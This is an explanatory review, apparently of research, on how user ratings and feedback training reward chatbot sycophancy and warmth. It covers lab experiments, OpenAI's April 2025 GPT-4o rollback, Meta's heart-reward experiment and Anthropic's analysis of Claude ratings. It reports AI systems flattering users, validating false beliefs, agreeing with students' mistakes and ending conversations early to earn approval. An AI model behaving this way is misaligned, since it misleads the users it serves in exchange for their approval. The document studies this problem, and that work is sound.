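Trust in the adviser's ability and integrity also rose, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a supportive one. The supportive replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things. Yet participants often described the chatbots that took their side as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether an adviser was fair may not reveal that it favoured them.

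In the second experiment, the researchers also told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had, although the replies were the same. People rated the quality 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it. But the supposed author made no detectable difference to how sure they were of being in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A belief about the adviser can therefore change a rating by as much as some of the differences in the table without detectably changing the advice's effect on the reader.

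It is less certain that the supportive replies were worse advice. The forum's verdict gives a standard for the imagined disputes, though only that of popular opinion, but there is none for the real quarrels. Some participants had presumably been treated badly and were right not to apologise. The outcome measures, intentions and letters, also don't show whether any friendship recovered.

The experiments also didn't include a neutral reply, so part of the difference in ratings could come from people's dislike of criticism rather than their enjoyment of support. The team had tried neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval.

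Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about people choosing agreeable AI, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. In it, 438 people picked a romantic or relationship problem that was on their minds and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its default behaviour. People were more drawn to the validating chatbot, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further.

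The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which fits with Naveed and Fain's finding that extra sycophancy did not raise approval. So which chatbot looks better could depend on the survey question. A company that asked "Did you enjoy the conversation?" would keep the default, while one that asked "Did you learn anything?" might replace it with the challenger.

But a feeling of having learned is also a kind of rating, and it can be wrong, as it was for the physics students in active classes. Longer messages are a better sign because they don't depend on participants' opinion of the chatbot, but they only show effort, and someone can write three thoughtful paragraphs and still make a bad decision about a boyfriend.

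### Tasks with a result to score

For their second study, Naveed and Fain chose a task whose results could be graded. They asked 198 other people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent cheaper headphones than the customer ordered and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a draft, got feedback on it at least twice from one of the four versions of the chatbot, and revised it. The chatbot could comment on the draft but not rewrite it. A different language model then scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which draft came first or which version of the chatbot had given the feedback.

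The emails improved on average by 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the baseline, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic version and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. The final scores didn't differ detectably once adjusted for the quality of the first drafts. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for people who used the other versions, but the extra words didn't detectably improve the emails.

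On this task, the version that people had liked least in the discussions helped about as much as the rest. Its resistance to pressure probably made little difference here, because people who want comments on an email about headphones have little reason to argue over facts. But the final scores had margins of error of about 0.15 points either way, half the average improvement, so one version could have been noticeably more useful without the study detecting it.

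A chatbot's agreement can do much more damage when the user has mistaken ideas about a difficult problem. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to improve two faulty programs. Each program contained four deliberate errors, and the students had 10 to 15 minutes for each. Every student used one chatbot for the first program and another for the second:

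1. Before either chatbot replied, a hidden step used the answer key to identify any misconceptions in the student's message.
2. Both chatbots received the resulting notes.
3. One chatbot had instructions to support the student's ideas, right or wrong. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct the mistakes.

With the correcting chatbot, students closed an average of 49 percent of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's score. With the agreeing chatbot, they closed 5 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. They asked the two chatbots a similar number of mistaken questions and relied on them about equally often, but the agreeing chatbot led them further in the wrong direction.

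Yet the students did not rate either chatbot significantly more helpful, reliable or enjoyable than the other. When the researchers asked about differences between the two, half the students said they had noticed none, and only seven described a difference related to agreement.

The interviews suggest why the failure had so little effect on the ratings. One student thought they had done worse with the agreeing chatbot because they asked uninformed questions. Another spent several turns trying to repair irrelevant code from the agreeing chatbot and explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". The correcting chatbot rightly warned a third student that the program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training data that wouldn't carry over to new data. The student didn't believe the warning, so they gave the chatbot a low score for reliability.

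With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference in ratings, so it can't show that the ratings were equal. It did easily detect the difference in results. The students could see performance figures for their programs, and they gave significantly higher scores after using the correcting chatbot when asked how much the program had improved, how engaged they had been and whether the chatbot had helped them consider other ideas. They had some sense of the better result but didn't clearly credit the chatbot with it.

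The difference of 44 percentage points is probably larger than it would be between ordinary chatbots. The correcting chatbot had an answer key, and the researchers encouraged students to begin with their own theories about the errors, which gave the other chatbot plenty to agree with. A student who only asked what was wrong with the code would have got similar replies from both.

### Agreement or tone?

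These experiments give good evidence that approval can differ from help, but much less evidence of how much of the approval comes from tone. Bo and colleagues varied agreement and tried to keep the chatbots otherwise alike, so their results don't show what a warmer tone would do. Naveed and Fain's objective version disagreed more and was also less supportive in manner, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which of these the participants disliked. Hall and Hart's comparison probably has the same problem, since a chatbot that validates people's thoughts about their love lives is likely to sound kinder than one that challenges them.

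The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues is more useful here because it varied the style of the replies separately from whether they took the reader's side. Supportive and critical replies each came in two styles, one warm and human-like, with emotion and informal language, and the other neutral and machine-like. Taking the reader's side raised rated quality by 0.64 points. After correction for multiple tests, the warm style had no statistically significant effect on rated quality, trust in the adviser's ability or willingness to return. It also had no detectable effect on how right people felt they were.

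This seems to conflict with the call-centre experiment by Packard and colleagues, in which warmer wording alone raised satisfaction by half a point. The difference in subject may explain why. Someone reading a judgement on whether they treated their sister badly has something more important to react to than its tone, whereas in a routine call to a retailer, the agent's manner may be the only thing that stands out.

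Warmth did matter for one measure, trust in the adviser's integrity. Agreement raised this trust less when the reply was warm, although the result was only just significant. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found something similar when 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. It either praised them or stayed neutral, and either came round to their opinion or kept presenting both sides. People rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

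| | Keeps presenting both sides | Comes round to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral manner | 3.71 | 4.09 |

People may become suspicious when a chatbot both praises them and agrees with them, but accept agreement in a neutral tone as sincere. If so, a company that removed the effusive praise from a sycophantic chatbot might make its agreement more convincing.

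That conclusion needs caution because participants hardly noticed the difference in tone. On a scale that covered warmth, friendliness and politeness, they gave the praising chatbot 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. The experiment was also designed to separate tone from content, but the praising chatbot's instructions suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", which express agreement as well as praise.

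Another problem is that in the imagined disputes, and whenever the debugging students were mistaken, the reply that agreed with the user was also wrong, at least by the standard of the forum or the answer key. To separate agreement from correctness, researchers also need cases where the user is right.

Take customers who, like the one with the double charge, have their own theory about a billing mistake. Suppose that plain replies to them earn these invented averages out of 5:

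| | The customer is right | The customer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent agrees | 4.3 (correct reply) | 4.0 (incorrect reply) |
| Agent disagrees | 3.3 (incorrect reply) | 3.6 (correct reply) |

Agreement raises the average rating by 0.7 points, from 3.45 in the bottom row to 4.15 in the top row. Correctness raises it by 0.3 points, from 3.65 for the two incorrect replies to 3.95 for the two correct ones. An experiment with only mistaken customers would compare the incorrect reply that agrees (4.0) with the correct reply that disagrees (3.6). The difference is 0.4 because, whatever numbers are in the table, this comparison gives the effect of agreement minus the effect of correctness. So if the readers in the imagined disputes placed any value on a correct verdict, the 0.64 points would understate how much they liked agreement.

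To measure the effect of tone, researchers would write a warm and a plain version of each of the four replies and randomly assign customers to the resulting eight groups. This effect would be the average difference in ratings between the warm and plain versions. If correctness raised ratings by 0.3 points among plain replies but only 0.1 among warm ones, warmth would also make ratings less sensitive to help, as assumed in the example of systems A and B.

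Both versions of a reply should contain the same facts and be about the same length, because people rate longer answers higher. Researchers should settle the wording in advance, since making a model warmer can also make it less accurate, and check with other readers that one version sounds friendlier. They should ask for ratings twice, right after the exchange and again once the customer knows whether the reply was correct.

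Some experiments have used parts of this design. Yazan and colleagues crossed tone with correctness in their quiz, but didn't collect satisfaction ratings.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people each put a question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It always gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People rated the information as more credible when the chatbot's style was more conversational, even though it was equally useless in either style. However, a conversational style is broader than a warm one. And because the chatbot never gave correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the style made people worse at telling true from false or just more willing to believe anything the chatbot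 told them.

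## What happened when AI companies relied on users' reactions?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have published accounts of how users' reactions changed their chatbots, or could change them. These accounts cover far more people than an experiment with volunteers can, and those people were using the products for their own purposes. But companies often change several things at once, and often don't check whether users got the help they needed. Meta's experiment with heart reactions avoids only the first problem.

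### The GPT-4o update

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it every few months by testing many small changes to its training separately, combining the promising ones and checking the result before release. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, the April update went like this:

1. Engineers had prepared changes intended to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. Each one looked beneficial by itself.
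2. One change added a reward based on thumbs data. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.
3. In combination, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
4. The combined model did well in most of the company's own tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users then tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it.
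5. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good response from users.
6. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

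The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a milder example. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal ChatGPT's flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used ChatGPT, all of which can favor a flattering model when people enjoy the flattery. The thumbs ratings were also used as a reward in training, so the test shared that reward's faults.

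Looking at whether users came back didn't help either. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the test were more likely to return daily to the new version. Meta's researchers had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them tended to stay, but flattery can evidently bring people back too.

There are two possible reasons why the public complained about a model that the trial users had liked. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whose tastes may differ from those of the average person who rates replies with a thumbs up or down. People also posted their replies online, and users may have enjoyed being called a genius less once they saw the model say the same to everyone else. Most users may still have enjoyed the new version, as the ratings indicated, but OpenAI was wrong to treat their enjoyment as evidence that the model was better.

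### What the testers noticed

Before each launch, OpenAI's experts chat with the new model in what the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. Three employees told them that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The team found the model too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a test result. In both, OpenAI gave good numbers from users more weight than the experts' doubts when it made the decision.

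The testers' concern about tone was useful because training had changed tone and content together, so the odd tone was a clue that something else might have changed. The more serious fault was in the content, since encouraging someone to act on a bad impulse does harm in any tone. But a company that dismissed complaints about tone as a matter of taste would miss such clues.

This doesn't show that vibe checks are reliable, though. The experts may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine, and companies have little reason to publish long explanations of such updates.

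### How much of the fault lay with thumbs data?

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy. To measure the effect of the thumbs reward, engineers would have to retrain the model without it and change nothing else, and OpenAI doesn't report doing this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the teams who examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

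Thumbs data can't be the whole explanation, because the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. These included the restored version, from late March, which OpenAI kept because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor. OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward in the April update, so the March version presumably didn't have it.

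The March version may have picked up the habit from a different kind of user reaction. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reports that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between two answers. ChatGPT offered people such choices millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", and some warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

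Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on users' choices showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. This resembles the invented system B, which earned better ratings without solving more problems. The two cases may differ, though, because users can prefer an answer for good reasons that such tests don't measure, such as a clearer explanation. Still, if the Journal's account is right, the April update probably worsened a problem that this training had already started.

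### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' hands-on checks, let volunteers try some models early and explain even small updates. Its first statement about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already announced changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

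OpenAI's promise about blocking launches is probably the most valuable, because an uneasy expert might notice a fault that a sycophancy test can't detect and that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI also found a new use for users' reactions. GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a router, a program that decides which of several models should answer a request. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, how often they prefer a response and whether answers are correct. This is safer than rewarding a chatbot for thumbs-ups, because the router doesn't write replies and is also trained on correctness. But it could still learn to favour whichever model pleases users most.

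GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team including Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Newsday reports that in December, Altman sent a "code red" memo asking for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation.

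Some users also protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users used GPT-4o every day, according to Fortune (2026), so the protest is poor evidence of what most people wanted. The October memo is more worrying. If a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic, users may become less enthusiastic, and managers will be tempted to reverse the change unless they have other evidence that the chatbot has improved.

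### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

OpenAI had changed several things at once, but Han and colleagues at Meta varied only the weight of one reward, the predicted chance that a user would attach a heart to a reply. They trained three versions of the same model, with identical rewards for helpfulness and safety. For each training prompt, the model wrote four replies and was then trained on the highest-scoring one.

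The team then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
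| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in length | – | +1% | −2% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28 percent increase means only 280 more per million replies. The researchers' margins of error are 19 to 37 percent for the larger increase and 1 to 19 percent for the smaller one. These margins are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one affectionate user may send dozens of prompts and leave several hearts. After correcting for this, the larger increase would probably still be clearly above zero, but the smaller one might not.

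This is the cleanest evidence from a deployed chatbot that a warmer tone gets better reactions. Users didn't choose which version they got, and giving hearts more weight led to more hearts. Answer length hardly changed, so longer answers can't explain the result.

The researchers also never told the model to be friendly. Training could have changed anything about the replies, and the most visible change was in their tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and sentiment-analysis software rated them as more positive. For example, one high-scoring reply to a user who expressed gratitude included a wish for a day full of "joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are most likely to care about tone.

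Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies, and they tended to end conversations. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply, particularly when a user's message was unclear. A customer with a double charge would be badly served if the chatbot said goodbye instead of asking which charge she meant.

The extra goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If that also held in the live test, raising the share of these messages from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would have increased hearts by only about 2 percent. Other closing phrases may have contributed, but most of the 28 percent increase must have had another cause, probably the more cheerful tone.

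### What the helpfulness score shows

Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with the smaller weight on hearts and by 16 percent with the larger one. The score comes from a reward model that predicts annotators' preferences, and nobody checked whether users got less help. Percentages also make little sense for such a score, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, which makes zero arbitrary.

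Under the formula, a drop of 0.25, from 1.53 to 1.28, means that annotators would prefer the reply from the version without the heart reward about 56 percent of the time. With the smaller weight on hearts, they would prefer it about 52 percent of the time. Both figures are approximate because they use average scores over many prompts. By this measure, the model became only somewhat less helpful.

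Helpfulness fell even though the team found that hearts and helpfulness tended to go together. They attribute this to training's limited budget, since effort spent on earning hearts can't go toward being helpful. Giving hearts a weight of 0.3 reduces helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70 to 54 percent. OpenAI's description of a weakened main reward fits this pattern, so a new reward may do harm by diluting an old one even if the two rarely conflict.

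The experiment may also overstate how much users care about tone compared with correctness. When the team read messages that had received hearts, they found factual answers that seemed correct as well as encouraging messages and friendly endings. But the model that predicted hearts was poor at assessing factual accuracy. Recognising a correct answer often requires knowledge of the subject, while a cheerful tone is visible in the text. Users may therefore have given hearts for both correctness and cheerfulness, while the model's predictions mainly reflected their preference for cheerfulness.

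The prediction model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, and the team relied on the separate safety reward instead. To limit the goodbyes, they recommended keeping the weight on hearts small and suggested that future versions could reward hearts only when a reply is already helpful.

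### Why another Meta team avoided training directly on thumbs

The team behind Meta's social chat characters decided against using such predictions as a direct training reward. Nie and colleagues had built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. They give four reasons for their decision:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and save it for the final answer. A model trained on their clicks learns to prefer long answers to questions, even when the character needs to ask something first.
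- Thumbs-ups tend to come at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and say good night. The model gives the credit to these pleasantries.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varies greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions well by recognising the use, without learning which replies are good.
- A reaction may reflect an earlier part of the conversation. If the user already sounds pleased, the model predicts a thumbs-up without paying much attention to the latest reply.

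The first two reasons match what happened in the heart experiment, where the chatbot asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. Both teams worked at Meta, so their findings aren't fully independent, but they studied different products.

Nie and colleagues compare the friendly endings to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The two are better treated as separate faults, because wishing someone a good night is warm but doesn't endorse anything they believe. A test of whether a chatbot agrees with false claims would miss the friendly endings.

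The team still uses predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversation, but in a more limited way. For each new version, existing models write several replies to real prompts, and the predictions help rank them. The best replies become training examples if they score high enough. This also favors replies that the predictions overrate, but the team rebuilds the set of examples only once per version. The heart experiment repeated its choice among four replies over roughly 10,000 training steps, which gave small biases many more chances to grow.

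The characters became more cheerful even though thumbs ratings were not used as a direct reward. Between the first and fifteenth versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies, and they may like cheerfulness as much as ordinary users do. This may be an improvement for a character meant to provide companionship, but a company that wants a neutral tone can't get one just by replacing users with annotators.

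A stylistic habit may grow during training even when the reward ignores it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They explain that the chat model imitates the style of earlier messages in a conversation, so they now clean up their training conversations as well.

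Their failed twelfth version, whose replies filled up with emojis, also shows why a second measure is useful. Its win rate was unusually high on prompts from real users but only 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testers. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

### Which conversations Claude's users approved of

Anthropic's evidence is about agreement and deference more than tone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of the company's chatbot, Claude, had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A Claude model read each one and judged whether it had the potential to harm the user in any of three ways:

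- It could distort their beliefs, for example by confirming that the government was plotting against them.
- It could replace their own value judgments, for example by declaring that their partner was toxic and that they must leave.
- It could take over personal decisions and actions, for example by writing romantic messages for them to send word for word.

Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated interactions overall. The pattern held across subject areas, so it doesn't just reflect people rating conversations about relationships differently from those about software.

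The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

This difference partly follows from how the model identified the cases. One sign of a distorted action was a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, in words such as "it wasn't me". Someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Signs of a distorted belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who write those tend to give good ratings.

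Even so, ratings can reflect harm only if the user discovers it before rating. If the customer with the double charge had rated the agent in April, she might have known about the charge by then. But a person who believes in a conspiracy may never discover the mistake, so asking for a rating later won't necessarily help.

The study can't show that harmful replies caused the better ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who ask a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may give higher ratings anyway. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, sometimes in emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED", and the study didn't separate whether users liked the agreement or the emphasis.

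Overall ratings are also unlikely to reveal harm this rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, both rated and unrated, 0.076 percent had severe potential to distort beliefs. Even if that share tripled, it would still be below a quarter of one percent. That is too small to change a company's average rating noticeably, and any change might well be upward.

### A preference model that hardly took sides

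Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role in training assistants, although developers now also use artificial examples based on written principles. They tested whether a standard preference model, another name for a reward model trained on preferences, would favour the kinds of replies that users had approved of:

1. A Claude model wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user invited a harmful reply, for example by asking Claude to make a moral judgment for them. The researchers kept the 360 that were most likely to produce one.
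2. Another Claude model wrote 32 replies to each.
3. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, picked the best from sets of increasing size.
4. The model that had written the conversations judged whether the chosen replies were potentially harmful.

Larger sets gave the preference model more replies to choose from, so the share of harmful replies it picked should have risen if it scored them higher than other replies and fallen if it scored them lower. The share changed little. The researchers also tried one selector that always picked a harmful reply when it could and another that always avoided them, which showed how far the share could have moved.

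This is mildly reassuring, since users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might lead one to expect a strong preference for harmful replies, and the preference model didn't show one. But it didn't discourage them either, so a chatbot that already made moral decisions for people would probably keep doing so. The neutral average could also hide mistakes, because the preference model might favour a harmful reply to one prompt and reject one for another.

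The artificial conversations don't represent normal use, and the model that judged the replies was unreliable. The researchers found pairs of replies that gave identical advice but received different verdicts because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such a phrase may encourage some people to think for themselves, but it may also be mere politeness. If so, the model treated a difference in tone as a difference in content.

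## Is a warm tone a defect, or part of the help?

An apology doesn't refund a double charge, so it makes sense to treat the apology's effect on the customer's rating as an error. But when someone writes to a chatbot because her father has just died, a correct answer won't solve her problem, and a kind reply may be most of what she needs. If she gives it a thumbs-up for its kindness, her rating is accurate. The extra hearts in Meta's experiment, which came mostly from companionship and role-play, may have been partly accurate for the same reason.

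The earlier formula for ratings, R = H + bW, counts all of warmth's effect as error. Suppose instead that a unit of warmth adds b points to the rating and is really worth c points to the user. Her total benefit is then V = H + cW, and the rating overstates it by (b − c)W. If help and warmth are unrelated, a developer who picks the highest-rated candidate gets only a share of the gain available from choosing by V directly:

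share = (sH² + b × c × sW²) / (sR × sV)

Here sV = √(sH² + c² × sW²) is the standard deviation of V. With the same invented numbers as before (sH = 1 and b × sW = 2), the share is 45 percent if warmth is worth nothing to the user (c = 0). It is 95 percent if warmth is worth half of what it adds to the rating (c = b/2). A company therefore needs a rough estimate of c before deciding how far to trust its ratings, and c is probably near zero when a user wants a refund and much higher when a user is grieving.

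### Kindness and bad news

Westendorp (2021) explains that patients who must cope with stress while taking in information remember less of it, so a doctor who eases the stress may help them remember more.

Researchers usually test the effects of a doctor's warmth with filmed consultations, since it would be unethical to assign real patients to a cold doctor. In *The power of clinicians' affective communication* (2014), 50 healthy women stood in for patients hearing that they had incurable cancer. When the doctor promised not to abandon the patient, the women were physically calmer and remembered more. *During bad news consultation patients remember more when doctor empathic*, from the Dutch health research institute NIVEL, reports that empathy particularly improved memory of the prognosis and the treatment options.

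Other experiments have had mixed results on whether a warm doctor helps patients remember what they are told. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a review, describes one trial in which a supportive doctor improved recall and another in which support made no difference. Kühne, Fauth and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression*, mention an experiment by Fogarty in which an empathic cancer doctor made viewers less anxious but slightly less accurate in remembering what he said. Lehmann, Labrie and colleagues (2020), in *Provider caring and structuring treatment information to improve cancer patients' recall*, suggest a possible reason for poorer recall. Caring raised trust among their 148 cancer patients and survivors, and people who trust a doctor more may rely on her and remember less themselves.

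Kühne and colleagues also showed 136 people with cancer or a mental disorder a practitioner giving a diagnosis, either with or without empathy. Viewers rated the empathic practitioner's communication skills at 2.76 out of 4 and the other practitioner's at 2.48. They rated their trust in the other practitioner at 2.58. Some of the advantage in rated skill is surely fair, because responding to a frightened patient is one of those skills. So kindness seems to ease fear fairly dependably, but that doesn't mean it also helps people take in advice.

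Some chatbot users report similar comfort. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. By their rough count of emotional words, about 10 percent of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.5 percent was negative. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming replies. One mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support had taken courage. Another user, who had health anxiety, wrote that ChatGPT made it worse by providing illness statistics when asked.

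The practitioner praised kindness, while the anxious user complained that the chatbot went along with a harmful request. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also distinguish empathic support from endorsement, and argue that training on users' immediate approval teaches models to confuse the two. A chatbot can tell a grieving woman that her anger at the hospital is understandable without agreeing that the hospital killed her father. It is unclear whether developers can train a model to offer such sympathy without also training it to agree.

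### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and asked it questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

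The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse, particularly when the researchers added a sad remark or a mistaken belief to the question:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
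| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| An emotion and a mistaken belief | 12.1 |

The paper's headline figure is a 10 to 30 point increase in errors, but the average increase exceeds 10 points only when the user is sad or mistaken. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Agreeing with the user also accounts for fewer of the extra errors than the title suggests. The warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher even when the user hadn't offered a wrong answer, so only about 4 of the 11 points for mistaken beliefs come from giving in to the user.

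Ibrahim and colleagues checked four other explanations:

1. Training might have damaged the models generally. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
2. The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877. Adjusting for length reduced the 7.4 points only to 7.0.
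3. Any further training might have had this effect. The researchers therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Errors changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.
4. The effect might be peculiar to training. But simply instructing three models to be warm also tended to increase errors, though by less and not consistently.

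The journal version is more cautious than the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Its title says that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, and the researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm will do so. The 7.4-point average is unchanged. The researchers added GPT-4o to the cold-training check, and the share of comparisons in which cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones fell from around 90 percent to 79 percent.

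### Was it the warmth or the training?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that separating the effect of warmth from that of the training conversations requires a comparison model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with ChatGPT's original replies and once with warm rewrites. Averaging their results across the three models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

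| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the damage on a mismatch between the long, rambling conversations in training and the short factual questions in the tests. Scores for empathetic counselling started at about 3.7, fell by 0.5 with the original replies and rose by 0.6 with the warm ones.

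They then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One version used warm replies throughout, and the other used a tone suited to the task: direct for mathematics, firm for mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on the warm version changed no model's score on the three tests in the table by more than 3 points. But scores were fairly easy to preserve this way because many examples came from the training portions of the same tests.

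Training on warm replies had worse results on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it otherwise gives. It lowered honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models, while training on varied tones changed them by −8, +20 and −6 points. Constant warmth seems to have reduced honesty, although a firm reply to a mistaken user may also have contained more correction than a warm one.

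The varied tones improved both empathy and some kinds of reliability in Llama. Its counselling score rose by 0.10, and it resisted agreeing with the user on 9.6 percent of test questions, up from 3.7 percent. But its score fell by 3 points on misconceptions and 4 on medical questions, and another model's counselling score also fell. Matching training to the task can improve empathy and accuracy together, but it didn't do so reliably.

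### How far the two results conflict

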